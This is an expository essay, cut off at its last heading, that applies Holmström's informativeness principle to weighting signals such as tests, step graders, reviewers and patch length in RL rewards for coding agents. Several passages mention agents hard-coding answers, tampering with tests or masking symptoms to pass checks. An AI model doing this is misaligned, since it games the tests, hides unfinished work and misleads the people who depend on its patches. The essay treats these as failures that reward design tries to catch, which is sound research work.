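# Holmström's informativeness principle and the choice of evaluation signals for a training reward

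## Hidden action, performance pay and training rewards

The informativeness principle is a result in contract theory, the branch of economics that studies agreements between parties with different information. Bengt Holmström proved it in 1979 while studying how to pay people whose effort cannot be observed, and Steven Shavell published the same insight that year. An employer who already pays a salesperson according to sales could also base pay on complaints, hours at the desk, or changes in a rival firm's sales. According to the principle, adding a measure improves the contract exactly when it provides information about what the salesperson did that the sales figure does not.

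Developers who train AI models with reinforcement learning face a choice that looks similar. Reinforcement learning scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more common, and developers have to decide what goes into the score. For a model that writes software, the score could include test results, grades for individual steps, a reviewer's opinion and the length of the code. How far a theorem about wages applies to that choice depends on how closely the two problems match.

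### The pay problem

The principal is the party who sets the pay, and the agent is the party whose behaviour it shapes. Holmström's Nobel lecture in economics, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), presents a model in which the agent chooses a level of effort *e* that the principal cannot observe. "Effort" covers a lawyer's diligence or a doctor's care as well as an employee's hours. Effort and luck (ε) together produce a payoff *x*, which in the simplest case is *e* + ε. The principal sees *x*, pays the agent *s*(*x*) and keeps the rest. The agent gets *u*(*s*(*x*)) − *c*(*e*), the satisfaction from the money less the private cost of the effort. Economists call *e* a hidden action and the difficulty it creates moral hazard.

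James Mirrlees, who first studied the problem in general form, preferred to describe the agent as choosing a probability distribution over results. Hard work, for example, makes a good quarter more likely but does not guarantee one. This description suits language models unusually well, since a language model is a probability distribution over outputs.

The contract must satisfy two constraints. The agent must do at least as well by choosing the effort the principal wants as by choosing any other. The agent must also be at least as well off as in the best alternative job, or the agent will not sign. Because of the second constraint, the principal bears the cost of any risk the contract imposes on the agent.

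Suppose a project succeeds with probability 3/4 if the agent works and 1/2 if the agent idles. The principal can judge whether the agent probably worked by using the outcome's likelihood ratio, which is its probability if the agent works divided by its probability if the agent idles. The ratio is (3/4)/(1/2) = 1.5 for success, which is evidence of work, and (1/4)/(1/2) = 0.5 for failure, which is evidence of idleness.

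Now suppose the agent runs four projects and the results are heads, heads, tails, heads. That sequence has probability 27/256 under work and 16/256 under idleness, a ratio of about 1.7. Any other ordering of three heads and one tail gives the same ratio, so a principal who knows the number of heads learns nothing more about the agent from the order. The number of heads is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it contains all the information in the results about whether the agent worked. A second record of the same results, copied from the first with random errors, would also add nothing. The result of a fifth project would add information, so it is an informative signal.

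A single toss of the same coin, with invented numbers, shows why exposing the agent to luck costs the principal money. The agent gets satisfaction √*w* from a wage *w*, so each extra dollar matters less than the one before, and the agent is averse to risk. Working reduces the agent's satisfaction by 1 unit, idling doesn't reduce it, and another job offers 9 units. If the principal could watch the agent, a flat wage of $100 for working would be enough, since √100 − 1 = 9. If the principal can't watch, the agent will idle under a flat wage. Work raises the chance of heads only from 1/2 to 3/4, so heads has to bring 4 more units of satisfaction than tails for working to be worthwhile. The cheapest wages that achieve this and still keep the agent in the job are $121 for heads and $49 for tails, which average $103 when the agent works. The extra $3 compensates the agent for bearing luck, and the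 principal has to give the agent a reason to work while paying as little of this premium as possible.

Holmström lists three cases in which the premium disappears. In the first, luck does not affect results. In the second, some results are impossible for an agent who has worked properly, so they prove slacking and the principal can punish them severely without putting a diligent agent at risk. In the third, the agent does not mind risk, so the principal can in effect rent the business to the agent for a fixed fee and let the agent keep whatever the business earns.

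### The training problem

The model in training is called the policy. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible output and draws one. A reward function scores the output, and an optimiser then nudges the model's parameters. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, reduces the nudge to one expression:

Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and π(*a* | *s*) for the probability that the policy gives to output *a* after prompt *s*. The gradient term ∇ log π is the direction to move the parameters to make that output more likely. Ψ measures how good the output was, and the update makes the output more likely when Ψ is positive and less likely when Ψ is negative.

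In many current methods, Ψ is the output's reward minus the average reward over several attempts at the same prompt. If a model tries a programming task eight times and three attempts earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0, the average is 3/8. Each success then gets a weight of +5/8 in the update, and each failure gets −3/8. If all eight attempts had failed, every weight would be zero and the model would have learned nothing from the task. Training repeats this update over thousands of batches or more.

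The model does not have to want the reward for this loop to work. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses "incentivises" to mean that training locally raises a behaviour's probability, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. This definition is enough to compare training rewards with pay.

They also separate what the principal values from what the training rewards. In a toy game, a solver answers or abstains, and an auditor may flag the answer. The principal values a correct, unflagged answer at 1.0, a wrong answer that the auditor catches at 0.5, an abstention at 0.1 and a wrong answer that the auditor misses at −1.0. The two players are trained on a different set of rewards, which a controller adjusts from round to round to find the set that produces the behaviour of highest value to the principal. A training reward is likewise a tool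 for steering the policy, and it can differ from the value of the result even when everyone involved is careful.

Many trainers also penalize drift. They keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, compare the probabilities that the copy and the policy give to the same text, and lower the reward as the two diverge. This is the KL penalty, named after Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It limits how far the policy can drift in pursuit of a score. Trainers now differ on whether to use it. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* of the accompanying course that the recipes for the GLM-5 and Kimi K3 models omit it. When Lambert and colleagues trained an agent for terminal work, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they set it to zero. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report*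 (2026) describes a recent coding model whose training keeps a KL term.

### A coding agent and its four signals

One example is a coding agent, a language model that receives a bug report and a code repository, reads files, runs commands and submits a patch (a set of changes to the code). The trainer wants the agent to fix the bug at its cause without doing damage elsewhere, but the agent might instead suppress the symptom or write code that handles only the tested inputs. The trainer has at least four signals for telling these outcomes apart.

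The first is an outcome check, a suite of unit tests that run automatically on the patched code. In *CodeLift*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise as a standard recipe for such agents. The suite usually includes tests that failed before the fix and should now pass, and tests that passed before and should still pass. KwaiKAT's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) counts a patch as correct if and only if it passes them all, but the team calls passing "necessary but not sufficient" for good training data, because some attempts that pass hard-code answers or tamper with the tests.

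A step grader provides process supervision by scoring an agent's intermediate steps. In *SWE-TRACE* (2026), an auxiliary model writes a rubric for each bug. The rubric's weighted criteria can cover which files are expected to be relevant, what kind of edit the fix needs, whether the agent avoids repeating useless checks, and whether it stays within a reasonable number of steps.

The reviewer's score is a rater judgment, made by a person or by a model in place of one. In *Orchard* (2026), a model judge gives 15% of the weight to whether the patch is minimal, addresses the root cause and touches only files that the agent had read. The other 85% goes to how well the agent tested its own work, so the same judge is also grading process, and rater judgment and process supervision overlap in practice.

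Patch length is an auxiliary metric that takes no extra effort to measure, but its meaning depends heavily on the task. The median task in Cursor's own benchmark changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks, so a 100-line patch could be terse or bloated.

These labels cut across other classifications in use. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, sorts rewards by source, human or automated, and separately by whether they score a whole output or its steps. Whatever the classification, the optimiser needs a single number. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, describes the reward function as a map from several objectives, among them correctness, efficiency, security and readability, to scalar learning signals. With *T* for the tests, *G* for the step grader, *J* for the reviewer and *L* for patch length, the simplest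 such map is a weighted sum:

*R* = *w*₁*T* + *w*₂*G* + *w*₃*J* − *w*₄*L*

Choosing signals then means deciding which weights should be nonzero. Real rewards can have more terms than this. Cursor scores correctness, succinctness and conformance to engineering principles. It also rewards coding style and communication, penalizes poor tool calls such as opening to-do items and abandoning them, and applies a penalty that rises with the number of tokens, tool calls and turns an attempt uses. Its engineers added more terms during training when they saw new behaviors, such as the model leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments.

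### What corresponds to what

Comparisons between alignment and the economics of agency go back at least to *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which devoted two paragraphs to the subject. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield gave the first extended treatment in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). They read a reward function as an incomplete contract, one that doesn't specify what should happen in every circumstance, and drew on law and economics for ways to cope with the gaps. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) credits them with the idea of the reward as a contract but describes their work as mostly conceptual. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield ask what to do about the things a contract leaves out, whereas Holmström's informativeness principle is about which of the available measurements to include.

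*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) treats the developer or user as the principal, the language model as the agent, and an action together with its reward as the contract. The table extends this pairing to the other parts of Holmström's model. The added rows are inferences from the two set-ups, and a question mark means there is no obvious counterpart.

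| Pay problem | Training problem | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Trainer | The team that sets the reward |
| Agent | Policy | The model writing patches |
| Contract | Reward function | The formula for *R* |
| Hidden action | How the policy goes about the task | Repairing the cause or masking the symptom |
| Payoff to the principal | Value of the result, often unobserved | Whether the bug is really gone |
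| Signals | Whatever the reward can depend on | *T*, *G*, *J*, *L* |
| Luck | Chance in sampling and scoring | An unreliable test, a reviewer's off day |
| Agent's cost of effort | ? | ? |
| Agent's alternative job | ? | ? |
| Wage bill | ? | ? |
| Cost of risk | ? | ? |

Even the filled rows are inexact comparisons. The trainer can log every command the coding agent issues, so the agent's action is hidden only in that nobody can easily judge what the commands do together. Holmström's principal also observes the payoff *x* and can base pay on it, while a trainer often cannot directly observe whether the bug is fixed.

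A model gives up no free time when it works, so it lacks one usual source of the cost of effort. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded from this in 2016 that, although people bring their own desires to a job, misalignment in AI comes entirely from the principal's inability to state the right reward. That may be too simple. Agarwal and colleagues assume that their solver gains something extra from misbehaving, because earlier training can push models towards plausible wrong answers. Such a pull would act much like a private cost of honest work. The KL penalty also discourages some behaviour, but the trainer sets it and can remove it, whereas an employer can't remove a worker's tiredness.

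A model also cannot turn the job down. Stańczak and colleagues treat a failure to converge on the desired output as the model's rejection of the contract. This stretches the analogy, because a failed training run does not set a lower limit on rewards the way a worker's alternative job sets one on wages.

The wage bill therefore matters little in training. Adding $1,000 to both wages in the coin example would cost the principal $1,000, whereas adding 1,000 to every training reward would cost nothing. It would also have no effect on average, because, as Lambert shows, shifting all the rewards for a prompt by the same amount does not change the expected gradient. Trainers do pay to produce signals, and human ratings are expensive, but the cost of a measurement does not depend on the score.

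Training has no counterpart to the cost of risk, and this is the most serious gap in applying the theorem to it. The expected gradient depends on average reward, with nothing like the √*w* that made the worker averse to risk. If the comparison stops there, training falls under one of Holmström's special cases, in which the agent is indifferent to risk. The principal then already gets the best possible outcome by paying on *x* alone, and no further signal, however informative, can improve the contract.

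## The informativeness principle and its proof

Holmström's theorem identifies the signals that let a principal give a risk-averse agent the same incentive while paying a smaller risk premium. In the coin example, the risk premium was $3. We can apply the theorem to software by treating the coding agent as if it were a human contractor with the same tastes, cost of effort and alternative job as the worker in that example.

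### Pay follows the likelihood ratio

Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) sets out the pay problem in a more general form. The agent's utility is *U*(*s*) − *V*(*a*), where *U* flattens as the pay *s* rises and *V* rises with the hidden action *a*. The principal has utility function *G* and may or may not be risk-averse. Both parties agree on the probabilities of chance events, and the agent must act before learning their outcome. The probability density of payoff *x* under action *a* is *f*(*x*, *a*).

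The contract must still persuade the agent to take the job and to choose action *a*. The best pay *s*(*x*) at each payoff then satisfies

*G*′(*x* − *s*(*x*)) / *U*′(*s*(*x*)) = λ + μ · *f*ₐ(*x*, *a*) / *f*(*x*, *a*)

Primes denote derivatives, and *f*ₐ is the rate at which the density at *x* changes as the agent's effort increases. λ and μ are the Lagrange multipliers on the two constraints. λ measures how much the principal loses by making the agent one unit better off, and μ measures how much the principal would gain if motivating the agent became slightly easier. Holmström proves that μ is positive, which means that even under the best available contract, the principal would like the agent to work harder.

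The ratio *f*ₐ/*f* is the likelihood ratio for a small change in effort. It is positive at payoffs that extra effort makes more likely and negative at payoffs that extra effort makes less likely, and pay rises with it. When the agent has only two actions and the principal is indifferent to risk, the formula takes a simpler form, which Holmström uses in the Nobel lecture:

1 / *u*′(*s*) = λ + μ · (1 − 1/ℓ)

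Here ℓ is the ordinary likelihood ratio of work to idleness. For the worker in the coin example this becomes √*w* = 10 + 3(1 − 1/ℓ), which reproduces the wages of $121 for heads (ℓ = 1.5) and $49 for tails (ℓ = 0.5).

The principal designs the contract so that the agent works, and can predict that the agent will. When the coin comes up tails, the principal therefore knows the cause was bad luck. Holmström finds it surprising that the formula for the best contract still looks like statistical inference, with a bonus for evidence of work and a deduction for evidence of idleness, even though the principal has nothing left to infer.

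Before anyone acts, the principal has to decide which outcomes will bring a deduction. A deduction for tails falls on a working agent one time in four and on an idle agent one time in two, so it deters idleness while imposing fairly little risk. A deduction for heads would fall on the working agent more often than on the idle one. The likelihood ratio ranks the possible deductions by how much deterrence each gives for the risk it imposes, and in 1979 Holmström called its size a benefit-cost ratio. The principal also has to go through with the deduction, because an agent who expected forgiveness for bad luck would idle.

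### When a further signal has value

Suppose both parties can also observe a signal *y*. The same derivation goes through with the joint density *f*(*x*, *y*; *a*), so the best pay varies with *y* exactly when the likelihood ratio does. Holmström calls *y* noninformative if the density splits into two factors,

*f*(*x*, *y*; *a*) = *g*(*x*, *y*) · *h*(*x*; *a*)

for every action *a* and almost every *x* and *y*. The action appears only in *h*, which does not contain *y*. This is the standard condition for *x* to be a sufficient statistic: once the principal knows *x*, the chances of the different values of *y* are the same whatever the agent did.

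The informativeness principle is Proposition 3 of the 1979 article. Let *s*(*x*) be an optimal contract that uses the payoff alone, and suppose the agent has a single best response to it that lies strictly inside the possible range. Then a contract *s*(*x*, *y*) that makes both parties strictly better off exists if and only if the density does not split in this way. Holmström summarizes this as "a signal is valuable if and only if it is informative". The same test works for a contract that already uses several signals, with all of them replacing *x*.

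Shavell's *Risk Sharing and Incentives in the Principal and Agent Relationship* (1979) also compares fees based on the outcome alone with fees based on imperfect information about the agent's activity. Holmström credits Shavell with independently proving that informative signals have value, and Frøystein Gjesdal with using the underlying argument in 1976 for signals that are independent of the payoff.

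Two versions of the coding agent's step grader, with invented numbers, show how the informativeness test works. The contractor's patch passes the tests with probability 0.8 after careful work and 0.4 after careless work, so passing has a likelihood ratio of 2 and failing has a ratio of 1/3. Under a contract based on the tests alone, the cheapest wages that make careful work worthwhile are $110.25 for a pass and $64 for a failure. They average $101, of which $1 is the premium for risk.

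Now add a grader that reads the contractor's intermediate steps. It approves careful work with probability 0.7 and careless work with probability 0.5, independently of the test result. The probabilities multiply, and every combination of results has its own ratio:

| Observation | Probability if careful | Probability if careless | Likelihood ratio | Cheapest wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests pass, grader approves | 0.56 | 0.20 | 2.8 | $110 |
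| Tests pass, grader objects | 0.24 | 0.20 | 1.2 | $102 |
| Tests fail, grader approves | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.47 | $84 |
| Tests fail, grader objects | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.2 | $50 |

The grader's opinion changes the ratio for a given test result, so it belongs in the contract. Including it lowers the premium from $1.00 to $0.72.

Suppose instead that the grader ignores the steps and re-reads the test result, getting it wrong 10% of the time. A careful contractor's patch passes and gets approval with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and a careless contractor's with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The ratio is 2, the same as for a pass without any grader. If the grader objects to a passing patch, the probabilities are 0.08 and 0.04, and the ratio is still 2. For a failing patch, the ratio is 1/3 whether the grader approves or objects. Since the grader's verdict never changes the ratio, it does not belong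 in the contract. In the teaching slides *Models of agency problems*, Jiang uses the same structure, the payoff plus some noise, as the standard example of a signal without value.

A trainer who ranked the two graders by how well each one, on its own, separates careful work from careless work would pick the grader that echoes the tests, even though it adds no information beyond the test results. That grader approves 74% of careful work and 42% of careless work, a ratio of about 1.8, while the grader that reads the steps has a ratio of 1.4.

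### Why an uninformative signal is worthless

Given any contract *s*(*x*, *y*) that uses an uninformative signal *y*, we can replace the varying pay at each payoff *x* with a single amount *s̄*(*x*) that gives the agent the same satisfaction as the varying pay gave on average. Because the chances of each *y* given *x* do not depend on the action, this average is the same whether the agent works hard or idles. The replacement therefore does not change the agent's expected satisfaction from any possible action, so the agent still accepts the job and chooses the same action.

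The principal, however, now pays less. Jensen's inequality is the fact that, for a curve that flattens out, the average height at several points is at most the height at the average of those points. Applied to *U*, it means that a risk-averse agent gets less satisfaction from a gamble over wages than from the gamble's average wage, so a fixed wage below that average is enough to replace the gamble. If the principal also dislikes risk, applying the inequality to *G* shows that the principal gains further from removing the gamble.

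For example, suppose the contract pays $121 for a passing patch that the echoing grader approves and $81 for a passing patch that it rejects. The average satisfaction is 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 9 = 10.8 for careful and careless contractors alike. A flat payment of $116.64 gives the same satisfaction, while the variable payment costs $117 on average, so the principal saves 36 cents on each passing patch by switching to the flat payment. With the grader that reads the steps, the same switch would remove an incentive to be careful, because the variable payment gives a careful contractor an average satisfaction of 10.4 and a careless one 10.

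Insurance deductibles follow the same logic. Locking the windows makes a burglary less likely but doesn't affect how much burglars take once they are inside. If precautions cut the yearly chance of a burglary from 4% to 2%, a burglary has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 whether the loss is $500 or $50,000. The size of the loss gives no further information about precautions, so making the customer's share depend on it would only add risk. Holmström shows that the best policy from a risk-neutral insurer charges a fixed deductible for any burglary and covers the rest. This argument fails when care also affects the size of the loss, as driving more slowly does.

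### Why every informative signal has value

Suppose that *y* is informative and that the principal starts with the best contract that ignores it. At some payoff *x*, extra effort must then make a set *Y* of values of *y* more likely relative to the others. At that payoff, the principal raises pay by a small amount δ when *y* is in *Y* and lowers it otherwise, by just enough to keep expected pay the same.

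The agent's expected satisfaction also stays the same, to a first approximation. Pay at *x* did not vary with *y* before, so the agent values a small gain and a small loss at the same rate, *U*′(*s*(*x*)). Over a small enough range, even a risk-averse agent is nearly indifferent to risk. The incentive, however, is stronger, because harder work now shifts probability towards the higher pay. The principal's gain is

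μ · *U*′(*s*(*x*)) · δ · *f*(*x*, *Y*) · [ *f*ₐ(*x*, *Y*)/*f*(*x*, *Y*) − *f*ₐ(*x*, *Y*ᶜ)/*f*(*x*, *Y*ᶜ) ]

where *Y*ᶜ stands for all the other values of *y*. Every factor is positive: μ by the earlier result, and the bracket by the choice of *Y*. The gain is proportional to δ, while the cost of the added risk is proportional to δ². For a small enough δ the gain is larger, and the principal can share it with the agent so that both are better off.

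Suppose, for example, that after a passing test the principal raises the contractor's satisfaction by 0.03 units if the grader that reads the steps approves and lowers it by 0.07 if the grader objects. For a careful contractor, these adjustments average to zero, since 0.7 × 0.03 = 0.3 × 0.07. A careless contractor loses 0.02 units on average. This extra deterrent lets the principal narrow the gap between the wages for passing and failing, so the contractor's pay depends less on luck. The narrower gap saves about 1.6 cents per patch, and the risk from the grader's errors costs less than 0.2 cents. Halving the adjustments would halve the saving but cut the cost to a quarter.

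The proof rules out a signal so noisy that it adds more risk than information, because the principal decides how strongly pay responds to the signal. Suppose a grader approves careful work 51% of the time and careless work 50% of the time. Under the best contract, pay for a passing patch differs by about 42 cents depending on the grader's verdict. The principal's premium falls by 0.08 cents, which is hardly enough to justify setting up a grader.

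Proposition 3 guarantees only that the value is positive. Holmström suggests as a rough guide that a signal is more valuable the more variation it causes in the likelihood ratio. For the contractor's square-root tastes, the premium in dollars is exactly 1 divided by the variance of 1/ℓ under careful work. The variance is 1 with the tests alone and 1.38 with the grader that reads the steps, so the premium falls from $1 to $0.72.

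### Signals about luck

A signal can be informative even if the agent has no influence on it. Suppose half of the contractor's tasks are easy and half are hard, and the principal can tell which is which. Careful work passes the tests on 95% of easy tasks and 65% of hard ones, while careless work passes on 70% and 10%. The overall pass rates are still 0.8 for careful work and 0.4 for careless work.

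| Observation | Probability if careful | Probability if careless | Likelihood ratio | Cheapest wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task, tests pass | 0.325 | 0.05 | 6.5 | $113 |
| Easy task, tests pass | 0.475 | 0.35 | 1.36 | $104 |
| Hard task, tests fail | 0.175 | 0.45 | 0.39 | $78 |
| Easy task, tests fail | 0.025 | 0.15 | 0.17 | $39 |

A task's difficulty changes what a test result implies about care, even though difficulty alone is no evidence of care, since careful and careless contractors each have an even chance of getting a hard task. On an easy task, failure is six times as likely after careless work as after careful work, but on a hard task it is less than three times as likely. Basing pay on both difficulty and test results cuts the premium from $1.00 to $0.76.

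Under Holmström's principle, an agent's pay should depend on the most informative measure of performance available. This corrects the controllability principle, an accounting rule that pay should depend only on what the agent can control. Read literally, that rule would exclude task difficulty. But test results depend on both the contractor's care and luck in the task, and the principal can use difficulty to remove some of the effect of luck. Comparing a manager with rivals in the same market works the same way, because the rivals' results show how good the market was. In the 1979 model, signals about the agent's action and signals about outside conditions must pass the same test of informativeness.

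Some signals are informative by themselves and also change how a given result should be interpreted, and these two effects can point in opposite directions. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2021), in *How Should Performance Signals Affect Contracts?*, consider the number of competitors as a signal about the manager of an established company. Having few competitors is a good sign by itself, since strong products may have kept rivals out. But it also makes profits easier to earn, so a given profit is weaker evidence of effort. The industry determines which effect is larger, and therefore whether the manager should be paid more or less for that profit when there are many competitors.

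Holmström illustrates the principle with a machine repairman. The repairman's effort *a* determines how long one part of the machine lasts on average. A second part, which the repairman cannot affect, lasts *k* on average, and the machine stops when either part fails. Both lifetimes follow an exponential distribution, so a working part is equally likely to fail at any moment, however long it has run. The principal always observes the running time *x* and may also learn which part failed.

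Fisher information, the average of (*f*ₐ/*f*)², is a standard measure of how much data reveal about an unknown quantity. Here the unknown quantity is *a*:

- running time alone: 1 / [*a*² (1 + *a*/*k*)²]
- running time and the part that failed: 1 / [*a*² (1 + *a*/*k*)]

Learning which part failed therefore multiplies the information about effort by 1 + *a*/*k*. If the two parts last equally long on average, the information doubles. If the second part almost never fails, checking which part failed adds almost no information. Holmström also assumes that the repairman has square-root utility for money, so the premium for any given effort falls by the same factor as the information rises.

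For the same running time, the best contract pays the repairman more when the other part failed than when his own did. The square root of the pay is λ + μ*x*/*a*² if the other part failed and λ + μ(*x* − *a*)/*a*² if the repairman's part failed. The running time affects the pay even when the other part failed, because a long run shows that the repairman's part survived at least that long.

### What the theorem assumes

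Holmström's derivation uses a shortcut called the first-order approach. It checks that the agent would not gain by working slightly more or slightly less, and assumes that no larger change would be attractive either. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014), in *The Generalized Informativeness Principle*, point out that the best-known conditions justifying this assumption for single-signal contracts are so strong that no standard probability distribution satisfies them.

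The assumption matters because the most tempting alternative may be a completely different kind of action. A later version, *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach* (2019), describes a manager who can invest in a sound project, shirk, or spend the firm's money on a hopeless project of great personal interest. Hours at the office help to detect shirking, but they are useless if the real temptation is the hopeless project, because the manager would put in the hours anyway. By analogy, a count of the files a coding agent has read may distinguish thorough work from slightly hasty work but do nothing to expose an agent that reads every file and then hard-codes the expected answers.

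They fix this by requiring that the signal change the likelihood ratio between the desired action and every alternative. Even then, the signal can be worthless when two alternatives are equally tempting. In their counterexample, a high value of the signal is evidence against one alternative and a low value is evidence against the other. Paying more for either value deters one deviation and encourages the other by the same amount, so the best contract ignores the signal. This balance has to be exact, and they prove that such cases disappear under almost any small change in the probabilities or the costs of effort. They also show that uninformative signals remain worthless without the first-order approach. So the principle still holds, but only for signals that bear on what the agent is tempted to do. The problem doesn't arise in the contractor's choice between careful and careless work, because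 there is only one alternative.

Another assumption is that signals are free. The grader that reads the steps saves the principal 27.6 cents per patch, so if each use cost 30 cents, using it would lose money even though it is informative. Holmström notes that the principal can instead check at random, or only after a bad outcome. Checking only the contractor's failed patches preserves 25.5 cents of the saving and costs an average of 6 cents per patch, because a careful contractor fails one time in five.

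The principal must also be free to choose any form of contract. Holmström warns that an informative signal may be useless if the contract has to be, for example, linear. In a modified example, careful work passes 80% of tasks of either difficulty, while careless work still passes 70% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If the principal can use difficulty freely, making the test result matter more on hard tasks cuts the premium from $1.00 to $0.64. If the contractor's satisfaction must instead be a weighted sum of the test result and the difficulty, the best weight on difficulty is zero, because the contractor would collect a bonus for hard tasks with or without care. The coding reward *R* is also a weighted sum. This suggests that, in training, a signal can be worth including in the reward and still be useless as a separate term.

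A simple contract can still benefit from an informative signal. Holmström shows that, under mild conditions, the principal can improve the contract even after reducing the signal to a yes-or-no result, such as whether a score is above a cut-off. Pass marks and bonus thresholds may be common for this reason.

### How far real pay follows the principle

Researchers usually test the theory on executive pay, because public companies disclose it. In one respect companies behave as the principle predicts. Most base pay partly on measures other than the share price, even though the share price might seem to be all that owners care about. In their 2021 article, Chaigneau and colleagues cite a finding that 70% of large US firms grant executives shares or options whose number depends on reaching a performance threshold. Of these firms, 86% use at least one threshold based on accounting results. The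 principle justifies using accounting results if they contain evidence of the executive's work that the share price does not.

Companies remove much less luck from CEO pay than the simple theory predicts. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001), in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, studied the 51 largest American oil companies between 1977 and 1994, when crude oil prices had large swings that no American executive could have caused. Under the theory, companies should subtract the effect of oil prices before rewarding the CEO. But a 1% rise in shareholder wealth was associated with a 0.38% rise in CEO pay overall, and a 0.35% rise when oil prices were the cause. Bertrand and Mullainathan found a similar pattern across 792 large corporations, using exchange rates or industry averages to measure luck.

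They suspect that many CEOs in effect set their own pay and take more when good times make shareholders less watchful. One piece of evidence is that each additional large shareholder on the board reduced pay for luck by 23% to 33%. An alternative explanation is that boom times raise what other companies would offer the CEO, but data on CEO turnover showed no sign of this.

Holmström gives a different reason for not removing oil prices entirely from an oil executive's pay. He argues that doing so would distort investment and other important decisions. Bertrand and Mullainathan reply that a company could reward exceptional foresight without rewarding the average executive for a price rise. Their explanation probably accounts for at least part of pay for luck, because the governance result is hard to explain if such pay is simply good contract design.

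A stronger claim, that CEOs gain from good luck without losing as much from bad luck, has not held up. There were hints of this asymmetry in the oil data, and later researchers widely accepted it. Daniel, Li and Naveen (2020), in *Symmetry in Pay for Luck*, tried more than 200 versions of the analysis on data from 1992 to 2014 and found no asymmetry. They could reproduce the earlier result, but it disappeared after small changes to the method and in data from 2002 onwards. Their work does not contradict the original finding that pay responds to luck in both directions.

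Contracts that compare executives with their rivals are also rarer than the theory suggests. De Angelis and Grinstein (2016) examined the terms of such contracts and found limited support for the idea that companies use them to filter out noise, and more support for the idea that companies are paying for talent relative to peers. Cabezón, Hoberg and Neretin offer another explanation in *There is value in collaboration* (2026), an article for the European Corporate Governance Institute. Penalizing a CEO for rivals' success discourages work that helps the whole industry, such as setting common standards. In their data for 1999 to 2023, executives earned less when unconnected peers did well, as the principle predicts, but more when fellow members of a trade association did well. The simple model leaves out this effect because its agent has only one task.

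Other evidence casts doubt on the trade-off behind the theorem. If risk makes incentives expensive, companies should use weaker incentives where results are more uncertain, but the data suggest the opposite, according to Prendergast's *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002). Virginia Tech's *Executive pay is starting to look the same everywhere* (2025) reports that CEO pay at public firms has become 24% more similar since 2006, although the most informative measures presumably differ between companies. It attributes the change to investor pressure and disclosure rules.

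The informativeness principle does not determine how pay should depend on the measures a company chooses. Firms commonly let accounting results determine how many options an executive receives. Chaigneau and colleagues argued in 2021 that these results should usually change the strike price (the share price above which an option starts to pay) instead. The number of options should depend only on signals of how precisely the share price measures effort, and accounting results are unlikely to provide such signals.

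## Why noise is costly when the learner is not risk-averse

An agent who does not mind risk needs no premium for bearing it, so the saving behind Holmström's theorem disappears. Harris and Raviv (1979), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information*, proved that for such an agent no contract does better than one based on the payoff *x* alone, even if the principal can observe the agent's action and the luck involved.

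The proof starts from any contract under which the principal keeps an average of *c*. If the principal instead offers the agent *x* − *c*, the principal gets *c* whatever happens, and the agent can earn the same average as before by behaving the same way, or more by behaving better. Suppose a passing patch is worth $300 and a failing one nothing, and that a contract full of graders and activity logs leaves the client with $100 on average. The client could instead charge the contractor $100 for the job and let the contractor keep whatever the patch is worth. Careless work that halves the pass rate from 0.8 to 0.4 would then cost the contractor $120 on average. This is the full loss to the two of them together, so no grader can improve on the incentive.

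The strongest objection to applying the theorem to training is that a policy is not risk-averse, so reducing noise saves no risk premium. The proof behind this objection requires an observed payoff, which a trainer often lacks. But even a trainer with a perfect test suite has a reason to care about noise that is unrelated to risk premiums.

### When pay has a floor

Economists have found that signals can be useful even when the agent is not risk-averse. The contractor who buys the job for $100 loses that money if the patch fails, and many agents can't afford such a loss. Under limited liability, pay cannot fall below zero, so the principal can motivate the agent only with bonuses.

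Suppose care costs a risk-neutral contractor $20 and the contractor has no other offer. With tests alone, the bonus for a pass must be $50, because care raises the chance of earning it by 0.4. The careful contractor then collects $40 on average, twice the cost of care. If the principal also uses the grader that reads the steps, and pays only for patches that pass and win approval, careful work earns the bonus with probability 0.56 and careless work with probability 0.20. A bonus of $55.56 is then enough, and average pay falls to $31.11, so the informative grader still saves money when the contractor is risk-neutral. With the grader that echoes the tests, the probabilities are 0.72 and 0.36, and average pay stays at $40.

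A more precise measure does not always save much. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014), in *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting*, added the condition that pay cannot rise faster than measured performance. The best contract is then a call option, which pays nothing up to a threshold and the full excess above it. Precision makes the option cheaper, but it can also weaken the incentive. If the threshold is so high that the agent needs both effort and luck to reach it, removing the luck eliminates most of the agent's chance of being paid. In the limit, the weaker incentive offsets the whole gain from precision.

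A signal also has no effect where the floor already holds pay at zero, as Chaigneau and colleagues showed in 2021. The contractor gets nothing for a failed patch whether or not the grader objects, even though an objection is further evidence of carelessness. A grader that could only tell one failed patch from another would therefore be worthless for setting pay, despite being informative.

The resemblance between binary or clipped training rewards and pay with a floor is mostly superficial. A reward of 0 still discourages an output once the trainer subtracts the average reward, and there are no excess bonuses to save. But training rewards also lose information at the bound. If a trainer adds 0.3 for the step grader's approval and then clips the total at 1, a passing patch scores 1 with or without approval. The trainer can fix this by rescaling the reward, but a principal can't remove the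 floor on pay when the contractor has no money.

### Noise costs samples

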